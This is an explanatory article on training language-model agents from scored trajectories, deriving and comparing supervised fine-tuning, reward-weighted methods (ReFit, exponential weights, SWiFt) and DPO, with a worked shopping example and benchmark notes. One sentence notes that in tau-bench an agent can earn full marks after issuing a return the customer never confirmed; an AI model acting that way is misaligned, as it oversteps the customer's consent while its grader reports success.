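# Direct preference optimisation for learning from ranked agent trajectories, compared with supervised and reward-weighted fine-tuning

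## What agent trajectories are and how a model learns from scored ones

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of outputs for the same request, raising the probability of the better output relative to the worse one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues developed the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) for single pieces of text, such as summaries and chat replies. Researchers have since applied it to agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps using a website, a search engine or a computer terminal.

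An agent's output is a whole attempt at a task, which can usually be scored, for example by whether the tests passed or the agent ordered the right shoes. Developers can use these scores for DPO or for two simpler methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce the good attempts, all with equal weight. Reward-weighted fine-tuning trains it to reproduce each attempt in proportion to its score. The three methods differ mostly in how they treat attempts that went partly or wholly wrong, which are common when the agent is weak.

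### One run and its probability

An agent receives an instruction, such as to buy waterproof sneakers in black and blue for under 90 dollars, and then works in a loop. It writes an action, such as a search query. The environment (here the shop's website) carries out the action and returns an observation, in this case the results page as text. The model reads everything so far and writes its next action. The loop ends when the agent presses "Buy" or reaches a step limit. The full record of instruction, actions and observations is called a trajectory, or run. Many agents also write a few lines of reasoning before each command. *Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024), an early application of DPO to agent runs, counts the reasoning and the command together as one action.

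The model under training is the policy: a probability distribution over the next action, given the history. Write $x$ for the instruction, $y$ for the run, $a_t$ and $o_t$ for the action and observation at step $t$, and $h_t$ for everything that came before $a_t$. The probability of a run is then a product with two kinds of factor:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\; p(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)$$

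The first factor is the policy's, and it depends on the model's parameters $\theta$. The second is the environment's, and no amount of training changes how the shop responds to a click. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, take the logarithm and show that the environment's part becomes a constant, which drops out when one maximises over $\theta$. What remains is the product that Song and colleagues write down directly:

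$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

Each action is a string of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, so the log-probability of a run is the sum of the log-probabilities of all the tokens the agent wrote. All the methods work with logarithms because the probability of a run shrinks quickly as the number of tokens grows. For example, five actions of 40 tokens each, with every token at probability 0.9, give the run a probability of about 7 in 10 billion.

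In practice a developer enforces this with a mask, a list with a 1 for every token the model wrote and a 0 for every other token. *Selective Rollout* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to run the whole trajectory through the model once to get a prediction at every position, then keep only the log-probabilities at the action positions. The observations stay in the context, so the model still reads them but isn't trained to predict them. Without the mask, training runs into large gradient spikes whenever the environment emits unexpected text. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) mask the passages that a search engine returns, also to keep training stable. Masking mistakes are easy to make and hard to notice, so *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends building the mask segment by segment while recording the run, then checking that it is as long as the token sequence and contains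 at least one 1.

Masking is only a convention, though. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) tested it by fine-tuning two small Qwen3 models on 50,000 terminal sessions in which about 45% of the tokens were observations. One version of each model learned from the actions only, and the other from both actions and observations. After SFT, the two versions scored about the same on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. They differed after a further round of online reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps producing new runs and learning from their scores. The 4-billion-parameter model then solved 7.2% of tasks on a single attempt with observation training and 5.6% without it. With observation training, the 8-billion-parameter model did worse on a single attempt (11.0% against 12.3%) but better when any of 16 attempts could count (27.0% against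 23.6%). Both of the 8-billion differences are under two standard errors, so most of the evidence comes from the smaller model.

This is consistent with the algebra. Mukherjee and colleagues show that maximising reward gives no reason to train on observations, but they don't rule out that learning to predict them helps the model. However, Zhang and colleagues trained on expert demonstrations, where every observation is worth predicting. Preference training also lowers the probability of the worse run, and without a mask it would teach the model that the shop's real replies in that run were unlikely, so the mask should stay at least for losing runs.

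### Where scores and rankings come from

The reward is the number a finished run receives. The sneaker task follows the pattern of WebShop, a simulated store that Yao, Chen and colleagues describe in *WebShop* (2022), with 1.18 million products from Amazon and 12,087 instructions from crowd workers. A program compares the purchased product with the request:

$$r = r_{\text{type}} \cdot \frac{\text{attributes matched} + \text{options matched} + \text{price within limit}}{\text{attributes requested} + \text{options requested} + 1}$$

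The price term is 1 or 0. The factor $r_{\text{type}}$ is low when the product is obviously the wrong kind of thing, as when a request for butter ends in plant-based meat with the same "non-GMO" label. The sneaker request has one attribute (waterproof), one option (the colour) and a price limit, so the denominator is three. Take four attempts at it, with rewards rounded to one decimal:

| Run | What the agent did | Reward |
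|---|---|---|
| A | Bought waterproof sneakers in black and blue, within the price limit | 1.0 |
| B | Bought waterproof sneakers within the limit, in the wrong colour | 0.7 |
| C | Bought sneakers within the limit, neither waterproof nor in the right colour | 0.3 |
| D | Paged through search results until the steps ran out, and bought nothing | 0.0 |

This graded feedback records that B came close and that C got something right. Binary feedback would record only whether each run succeeded, giving A a 1 and the rest a 0. Many environments provide only binary feedback. A test suite for a coding task either passes or fails, and Jin and colleagues reward a search agent only when its final answer exactly matches the correct one. Ordinal feedback ranks the runs, A above B above C above D, without showing how far apart they are, so B could be nearly perfect or nearly useless. Human labellers often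 give ordinal feedback because people find it easier to choose the better of two answers than to score either one. Rafailov and colleagues use standard statistical models of choice to handle both pairs and longer rankings.

One can always turn graded scores into a ranking, or into successes and failures, but cannot recover the graded scores from either. Binary scores also produce ties. B, C and D all get the same score, so a method that learns from comparisons can pair each of them with A but cannot learn from comparing B with D.

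A language model can judge a result when no program can check it. *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey by Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), cites agreement of over 80% between strong model judges and human evaluators on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations. Agent runs are harder to judge, and a weak judge can give very inconsistent verdicts, which make any ranking based on them noisy. In *StableToolBench*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 decide which of 200 tool-use tasks were solvable. It counted 168 in one evaluation and 116 in another, although the tasks were the same.

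Besides WebShop, five test environments matter for comparing the training methods:

- ScienceWorld, by Wang, Jansen and colleagues (2022), is a text simulator with 30 elementary-school science tasks, such as finding out whether a fork conducts electricity, and its score climbs from 0 to 1 as the agent meets subgoals.
- Household chores written out as text games make up ALFWorld, which Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) built with six types of task and with test rooms both familiar and new; Song and colleagues use it with a binary reward.
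- StableToolBench tests whether an agent can answer requests by calling online services, with stored or simulated replies standing in for services that have gone offline, and GPT-4 both grades single answers and picks the better of two.
- In the retail part of τ-bench, by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), the agent handles 115 customer-service cases for a customer whom another language model plays, and it earns a 1 only if the shop's database ends in the correct state and the customer has received the required information.
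- Mind2Web, by Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023), contains 2,350 tasks that people carried out on 137 real websites, and the model has to predict each recorded action from a saved copy of the page.

Unlike in the other benchmarks, the model's choice in Mind2Web never changes what it sees next. The benchmark therefore measures agreement with a human's recorded steps and counts a sensible alternative route as an error. *ScribeAgent* (2024) reports that even a click on a functionally identical element can count as wrong. An improvement on Mind2Web is therefore weaker evidence that a model has become better at finishing tasks than an improvement in an environment that responds to its actions.

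The interactive environments also have weaknesses. In τ-bench, an agent can get a full score even if it breaks the shop's rules by issuing a return that the customer never confirmed. The customer's replies also vary from run to run, so a run may succeed partly by luck. A single final score also gives less information about any one action as runs get longer. In Song and colleagues' data, expert runs average 4.9 turns in WebShop, 10.1 in ALFWorld and 14.4 in ScienceWorld.

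### The objective behind the methods

The obvious goal is a policy with the highest possible expected reward. Most work on language models adds a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model that is usually taken after SFT:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. To compute it, one draws runs from the policy and averages the logarithm of how much likelier each run is under the policy than under the reference:

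$$\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The environment's factors are the same in the numerator and denominator, so they cancel, and only the agent's own tokens count here too. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the model is penalised for moving away from the reference model.

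Suppose that A, B, C and D are the only possible runs and that the reference gives each a probability of 25%. Its expected reward is 0.5, with no KL penalty. A policy that always produces A has an expected reward of 1.0 and a KL divergence from the reference of log 4, about 1.39. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.14 and the policy scores 0.86, which is better than the reference's 0.5. With $\beta = 1$, the penalty is 1.39 and the policy scores −0.39, which is worse.

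Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for penalising a policy that moves away from the reference model. First, a reward model learned from human preferences is accurate only for text like the text it was trained on, so a policy that moves too far will find outputs that score well but read badly. Second, the penalty preserves variety, whereas maximising reward alone tends to collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The first reason is somewhat weaker when a program checks the result, though programs can also miss errors, as the unconfirmed return in τ-bench shows.

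The best policy under this objective has an exact formula, and the derivation takes only a few lines. Put both terms under one expectation, divide by $-\beta$, and the maximisation becomes a minimisation:

$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right]$$

Now define a new distribution by multiplying the reference probability of every run by the exponential of its reward over $\beta$. The sum $Z(x)$ makes the results add up to one:

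$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \exp(r(x,y')/\beta)\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)$$

Substituting this into the minimisation turns it into

$$\min_\pi\; \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\right) - \log Z(x)$$

The last term does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is $\pi^*$ itself. For the four runs it looks like this:

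| Run | Reward | Reference | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 25% | 38% | 95% |
| B | 0.7 | 25% | 28% | 5% |
| C | 0.3 | 25% | 19% | 0.09% |
| D | 0.0 | 25% | 14% | 0.004% |

The optimum depends on the reference as well as the reward. If the reference had made A a hundred times less likely than B, B would still be about five times as likely as A at the optimum with $\beta = 0.1$, because a reward advantage of 0.3 multiplies A's relative odds by only about 20. A run with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability whatever its reward. $Z(x)$ absorbs any bonus added equally to every run of a task, so only differences in reward between runs of the same task affect the optimum.

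The derivation also assumes that the policy can be any distribution over runs, but an agent controls only its actions. This makes no difference in WebShop, where the same clicks always lead to the same pages. In τ-bench the formula is an approximation, because it would put extra probability on runs where the customer happens to be clear, and no policy can make such customers more likely.

A developer can't compute the optimal policy directly from the formula, because $Z(x)$ sums over every run the agent could produce, which is far too many to list. The developer has to approximate the policy using a finite set of recorded runs. With the four sneaker runs, SFT in its usual filtered form would train on A alone, reward-weighted fine-tuning would train on A at full weight and on B and C at lower weights, and DPO would train on pairs such as A preferred to B or B preferred to D.

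## Supervised and reward-weighted fine-tuning on scored runs

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first in training an agent, because all it needs is a set of runs worth copying. These often come from an expert, which can be a person or a stronger model. The loss is the negative log-probability of the actions in those runs, averaged over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\right]$$

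The reward appears nowhere in this formula, so it can affect training only through the choice of runs. Reward-weighted fine-tuning multiplies each run's term by a weight $w$ that depends on the reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{w}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[w(x,y)\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\right]$$

Plain SFT sets $w$ to 1 for every run. Filtered imitation and reward-weighted methods differ from it only in the formula for $w$.

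### Expert runs and compounding errors

During training, the model predicts each action from a history that the expert produced, but when it works alone, it continues from its own history. If it clicks on the wrong product, it may reach a page that appears in no expert run, where its next action is more likely to be wrong. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a model that errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the expert's histories can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps. This is because the chance of a first mistake during the run is at most $T\epsilon$, and up to $T$ steps can go wrong after it.

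If the only reward is a final score between 0 and 1, a ruined run loses at most one point, so the expected loss is at most about $T\epsilon$, which is still large for long tasks. A model with a 1% chance of departing from the expert at each step completes a five-step WebShop purchase without a departure 95% of the time, but an 80-step software task only 45% of the time. Not every departure ruins the run, since an agent can often go back a page.

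Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner acts, the expert records what it would have done at every point the learner reached, and the learner trains on all the data collected so far. Mistakes then grow only in proportion to $T$, provided the expert could recover quickly from the learner's errors.

The quadratic worst case may be too pessimistic for language models. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, point out that it comes from analyses that count wrong actions, whereas SFT minimises a negative log-probability. That loss is summed over the whole run, so a low value limits how far the model's distribution over entire runs can differ from the expert's. They prove that the number of expert runs needed does not grow with task length if the total reward has a fixed range, the model uses the same parameters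 at every step, and it can represent the expert's policy. A language-model agent with a final score meets the first two conditions, but the third is doubtful when a small model copies a much larger one. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) studies that case and finds that changing the training objective can reduce the compounding of errors, but that no efficient algorithm can reduce it beyond a certain limit.

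Measurements on software agents suggest that the problem is real but moderate. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, compared runs by a student model with runs by its expert and found that they diverged further as the runs went on. They then let the student start each task and handed over to the expert at a random turn among the first 30. They trained the student only on the expert's part of runs whose final code passed the tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from GitHub, this improved results by a relative 14% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 13% for a 32-billion-parameter model, compared with training on full expert runs.

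Expert runs can also contain actions that the model finds very unlikely, and SFT pushes hardest on these. At the model's output layer, the size of the gradient on a token's logit is one minus the token's probability, so it is 0.99 for a token at 1% and 0.01 for a token at 99%. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, attribute poor generalisation to this and multiply each token's loss by the token's current probability. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 15.9% before training, 18.0% after SFT and 31.6% with their change. The change also makes the model learn slowly from tokens to which it gives low probability, which is a drawback if the purpose is to teach it something new.

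A higher score after SFT is not always an advantage either. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, found that some models with higher scores after SFT did worse than lower-scoring ones once all had gone through the same online reinforcement learning. Their method gives less weight to tokens whose recorded continuation the model would be unlikely to produce. Both of these experiments used puzzles or mathematics, with no environment to act in, so they are only indirect evidence about agents.

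### Filtered imitation

An agent can also learn from its own runs. In filtered imitation, the developer samples several runs per task, sets $w = 1$ for runs whose reward passes a threshold and $w = 0$ for the rest, and applies the SFT loss. It isn't obvious why a model should improve by copying itself. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, explains it with Bayes' rule. Write $\pi_0$ for the policy that produced the runs. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, training on the successful ones gives

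$$\pi_+(a \mid h) = \pi_0(a \mid h)\;\frac{P(\text{success} \mid h, a)}{P(\text{success} \mid h)}$$

An action that leads to success twice as often as the average action at that point therefore becomes twice as likely. Russo proves that this update can never lower the success rate, but it may barely raise it. For example, an agent might face a single choice between two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and pick each equally often. After the update, it picks them 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, which raises its success rate from 50% to 50.005%. Always picking the better action would have given 50.5%.

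Repeating filtered imitation with fresh runs helps. If the agent collects new runs after every gradient step, the procedure becomes online reinforcement learning, and Russo shows that it then follows the same direction as REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm. Filtered imitation differs from REINFORCE when it reuses old runs for many steps, which is attractive when runs are expensive.

The guarantee assumes a perfect fit, and results in practice can be much worse. Lauffer and colleagues found that training on some of a student's own runs severely degraded it, even though every run had passed all the tests. In these runs, the student kept reading files in chunks before eventually fixing the bug. Dozens of nearly identical actions dominated the gradient, and the student learned to loop. The researchers removed any run with the same action three times in a row, or with 20 or more consecutive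 file-reading commands. The final reward can't identify such runs because it measures only the outcome.

When rewards are graded, the developer has to choose the threshold. Russo illustrates the trade-off with 100 options. Ninety-nine have rewards that average 0.5 but vary widely, and one reliably gives about 0.9. A fairly high threshold singles out the reliable option and works better than weighting by reward. A threshold close to 1 lowers average performance because it favours the volatile options, whose rewards are occasionally near the maximum. An agent's early actions can look volatile in the same way, because the final score also depends on its later actions.

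### Reward weighting as a lower bound

Weighting by the reward itself avoids choosing a threshold. Mukherjee and colleagues derive this method from the goal of maximising expected reward. The difficulty is that the expectation is over runs from the new policy $\pi_\theta$, while the developer has logged runs from $\pi_0$. A standard correction multiplies each logged run by the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies:

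$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\right]$$

This is exact as long as $\pi_0$ could have produced every run that $\pi_\theta$ can, but the ratio is a product over all the agent's tokens and can become very large. If each of 200 tokens becomes 5% more likely, the ratio is about 17,000, and a single run can outweigh the rest of the dataset.

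To get rid of the ratio, Mukherjee and colleagues use the inequality $u \ge 1 + \log u$, which holds for every positive $u$. They set $u$ to the ratio and multiply both sides by the reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\left[r(x,y)\left(1+\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\left[r(x,y)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right] + C$$

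The constant $C$ contains everything that does not depend on $\theta$. The rest is the log-likelihood of the logged runs with each run weighted by its reward, which is $-\mathcal{L}_w$ with $w = r$. The resulting algorithm, called ReFit, needs only a small change to ordinary SFT code.

The multiplication requires non-negative rewards because a negative reward reverses the inequality. A run scored −1 would contribute an upper bound, and adding that to the lower bounds from other runs would give neither an upper nor a lower bound.

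The two sides of the inequality are equal only at $u = 1$, so the bound is tight only when the new policy equals the old one. Their slopes also match there, so the first training step goes in the same direction as a true policy gradient. After that the gap grows quickly. The bound replaces the ratio of 17,000 with $1 + \log 17{,}000$, or about 10.7. A loose bound can still be useful, because it starts out equal to the true expected reward, so any policy that raises the bound has raised the expected reward by at least as much.

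For the four sneaker runs, each with a starting probability of 25%, the bound and the expected reward both start at 0.5. The policy that maximises the bound gives each run a probability proportional to its reward: 50% for A, 35% for B, 15% for C and 0% for D. This raises the bound to 0.69 and the true expected reward to 0.79. Always producing A would earn 1.0, but ReFit keeps B and C because the bound goes to minus infinity as the probability of either approaches zero.

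Filtered imitation is the special case in which rewards are 0 or 1. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) writes out the proof for that case, following Qin and Springenberg's *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Qin and Springenberg also tighten the bound by restoring a version of the probability ratio as a weight. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) tests this variant as a baseline and clips the weights using the values 0.2 and 1.8 to keep them from exploding.

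Reward weighting can also be seen as a form of filtering. Russo treats a run with reward 0.7 as one that counts as a success with probability 0.7. Averaged over many runs, filtering on these random labels gives the same loss as weighting by the raw rewards. ReFit therefore shares filtered imitation's guarantee that an exact update cannot lower the expected reward, and its updates are also conservative.

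However, raw weights depend on where the scale starts. If scores range from 9 to 10, the worst run gets 90% of the best run's weight, so the model imitates all the runs almost equally. Mukherjee and colleagues rescale their rewards from 0–10 to 0–1, but that would not help much if the runs still scored close together near the top.

### Exponential weights

Another derivation starts from the policy that is optimal under the KL penalty, $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Nobody can sample from $\pi^*$ directly, but a developer can train the model to imitate it using runs from the reference model. Minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$ means maximising the expected log-likelihood of runs from $\pi^*$, and substituting the formula for $\pi^*$ gives

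$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right] = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

This is again a weighted SFT loss, with $w = \exp(r/\beta)/Z(x)$. The weights are always positive, even for negative rewards. When $\beta$ is large, they are nearly equal and training is close to plain imitation. As $\beta$ shrinks, almost all the weight moves to the best run.

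Reward weighting is much older than language-model agents. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021) traces it to Peters and Schaal, who in 2007 adapted earlier work by Dayan and Hinton to robot control and named the algorithm reward-weighted regression. Their version covered only immediate rewards, and other researchers extended it to whole episodes. Papers have since used the name for both raw and exponential weights, so the exact formula varies between them.

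Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, subtract a baseline before taking the exponential:

$$w_t = \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - V(h_t)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $V(h_t)$ is a learned estimate of the expected reward from that point on. An action therefore gets a large weight when the run's final reward is much higher than $V(h_t)$, as when the agent recovers from a bad start. Their version also handles rewards that arrive during the run. In their experiments on simulated robots, using $V(h_t)$ as a baseline made a large difference.

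Even a crude baseline, such as the average reward of the runs on the same task, matters when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose two runs on an easy task score 0.9 and 1.0, and two runs on a hard task score 0.0 and 0.1. With $\beta = 0.1$ and no baseline or division by $Z(x)$, the easy runs get about 8,100 times the weight of the hard ones. After subtracting each task's average, the weights are 0.61 and 1.65 on both tasks. Very large weights can also make gradients explode, so Peng and colleagues cap them at a fixed value.

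### Standardised rewards and negative weights

ReFit and exponential weighting never give a run a negative weight, so they lower a bad run's probability only by raising that of others. Mukherjee and colleagues' second algorithm, SWiFt, pushes bad runs down directly. The developer samples $m$ runs of each task and replaces each reward by its distance from the task's average, in units of the standard deviation:

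$$\tilde r_i = \frac{r_i - \hat\mu(x)}{\hat\sigma(x)}, \qquad \hat\sigma(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(r_i - \hat\mu(x)\right)^2}$$

Above-average runs get positive weights and below-average runs get negative ones. Standardising is mainly meant to reduce noise in the gradient. SWiFt did somewhat better than ReFit in the paper's question-answering tests. The paper also shows that standardising leaves the goal unchanged if a single policy is best on every task. That condition is plausible for a large model, which can adapt its behaviour to the instruction. If a model has to trade tasks off, however, dividing by $\hat\sigma$ gives extra importance to tasks on which the runs' scores barely differ.

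With standardised rewards, the training objective is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on the expected standardised reward, since half the terms may have the wrong sign. Mukherjee and colleagues can only bound the gap between the two, and their bound depends on the largest value of $u - 1 - \log u$, which grows without limit as a run's probability falls towards zero. The model can therefore keep lowering its training loss forever by making run D less likely, long after it has stopped producing D. Because the loss has no minimum, the developer has to stop training in time. Mukherjee and colleagues go through the data only once.

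Zhang, Xu and colleagues include a partial safeguard in their optional penalty for failed runs. They multiply the penalty by the ratio of the run's probability under the current model to its probability under the policy that produced it. The penalty therefore shrinks, down to a preset minimum, as the model becomes less likely to produce the failed run.

### The four sneaker runs under each weighting

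The table gives the weights for the four attempts at the sneaker task. The exponential weights add up to one.

| Run | Reward | Filter at 0.9 | Raw reward (ReFit) | Exponential, β = 0.5 | Standardised (SWiFt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right sneakers | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.52 | 1.14 |
| B: wrong colour | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| C: not waterproof, wrong colour | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.13 | −0.45 |
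| D: bought nothing | 0.0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.07 | −1.14 |

If these were the only possible runs and the model fitted the weights perfectly, the expected reward would rise from 0.5 to 1.0 with the filter, 0.79 with raw rewards and 0.76 with exponential weights. SWiFt has no final optimum, but as it pushes the probabilities of C and D towards zero, those of A and B approach 71% and 29%, which gives an expected reward of 0.91. The filter gives the highest expected reward partly because the example is small. It discards three of the four runs, and a real dataset may contain few perfect runs.

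B contains a good search for waterproof sneakers and one bad click on the colour. Filtering excludes both from training. Every other method makes both more likely, including SWiFt, which does so because B's score is above average. Choosing the right colour in A is still reinforced more strongly than choosing the wrong colour in B, so the agent should improve, but no training signal marks the click itself as a mistake.

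ReFit and exponential weighting both train the model slightly on every action in C, including buying the wrong shoes. SWiFt makes all of C's actions less likely, even those that kept the purchase within the price limit. ReFit does not train the model on D, while SWiFt makes D's actions less likely. Exponential weighting still trains the model slightly on D's paging through results until time runs out, although D's share of the weight would be negligible with $\beta = 0.1$.

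SWiFt has an advantage over weighting by raw rewards on steps that the runs share. If all four runs began with the same search query, their SWiFt weights on that query would add up to zero, so training would have no net effect on it and would act only where the runs differ. With raw rewards, the query would get a total weight of 2.0, twice that of any step that only A took.

### Tasks where every run fails

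If all four runs had scored 0, the filter would keep none of them, and ReFit would give them all a weight of zero. SWiFt would divide by a standard deviation of zero, so the developer needs a rule for skipping such tasks. Exponential weighting would give every run the same positive weight and train the model to copy four failures. This would be harmless with unlimited runs, since imitating a fair sample of its own behaviour leaves a model unchanged, but with only four it makes those particular failures more likely. It is safer to drop these tasks before computing exponential weights.

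Partial credit especially affects SWiFt. If two runs score 0.1 and two score 0, their standardised weights are 0.87 and −0.87, the same as if the better two had scored 1. This is useful if 0.1 reflects real progress on a hard task. But if the difference comes from an unreliable judge, SWiFt amplifies noise that would have little effect under ReFit.

More rounds of training do not necessarily solve the problem. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that repeated filtered imitation converges to the best policy that uses only actions the starting policy already takes. This method cannot improve the policy in any situation from which the starting policy never succeeds. A language model gives almost every action some probability, so success is rarely impossible, but a success that happens once in a million runs will almost never appear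 in a sample of four. The agent then needs expert runs, or an expert that takes over partway through, as in Lauffer and colleagues' experiments.

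## The preference loss for a pair of trajectories

DPO requires only a label for which of two runs on the same task is better. Its loss is derived from the same KL-penalised optimum as the exponential weights, together with a statistical model of how often the better run wins a comparison.

### From the optimal policy to the loss

The optimal policy multiplies each run's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and divides by $Z(x)$. Rafailov and colleagues take the logarithm of this formula and solve it for the reward:

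$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The reward is therefore $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the run's probability under the optimal policy and its probability under the reference, plus a constant that is the same for every run of the task. For the sneaker runs with $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy raises the probability of A from 25% to 38% and lowers that of D from 25% to 14%. The logarithms of these two ratios are 0.43 and −0.57, and their difference of 1.0 equals the difference in reward.

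The model of comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a run with reward $r_1$ beats a run with reward $r_2$ on the same task:

$$P(\text{first run wins}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two runs with equal rewards each win half the time. In the sneaker example, A beats B with probability 57% and D with probability 73%.

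This model depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Both runs start from the same task, so both rewards contain the same term $\beta \log Z(x)$, which cancels. This removes the sum over all possible runs that made the optimal policy impossible to compute. A developer can't pair runs on different tasks, because their values of $Z$ would differ and the terms wouldn't cancel.

What remains is a preference probability written in terms of $\pi^*$ and the reference. The last step is to put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and choose $\theta$ to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. Call the winner $y_w$ and the loser $y_l$. The winner's log-ratio is its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference:

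$$\Delta_w = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$$

The loser's log-ratio, $\Delta_l$, has the same form. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\right]$$

The expression inside $\sigma$ is the margin.

As in the KL divergence, the environment's replies cancel within each log-ratio:

$$\log \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\; p(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid h_t)\; p(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)} = \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

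It doesn't matter that the winner and the loser saw different pages, because the cancelling happens separately within each run.

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that any reward function can be written as a policy's log-ratio, up to a constant for each task, provided the reference gives every run a probability above zero. This assumes the policy can represent any distribution over runs, so *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) states the equivalence for tabular policies, which have a separate parameter for every choice. A neural network shares its parameters among all runs and may be unable to represent the exact optimum. In that case, DPO finds the policy that best fits the recorded comparisons, which may not be the one with the highest penalised reward.

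### One training step

Write $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$ for $\beta$ times a run's log-ratio, the reward that the current policy implies. The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

A training step moves against this gradient, raising the winner's log-probability and lowering the loser's with equal weight. That weight is $\beta$ times the probability of the wrong order under the implied rewards, so pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little influence. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

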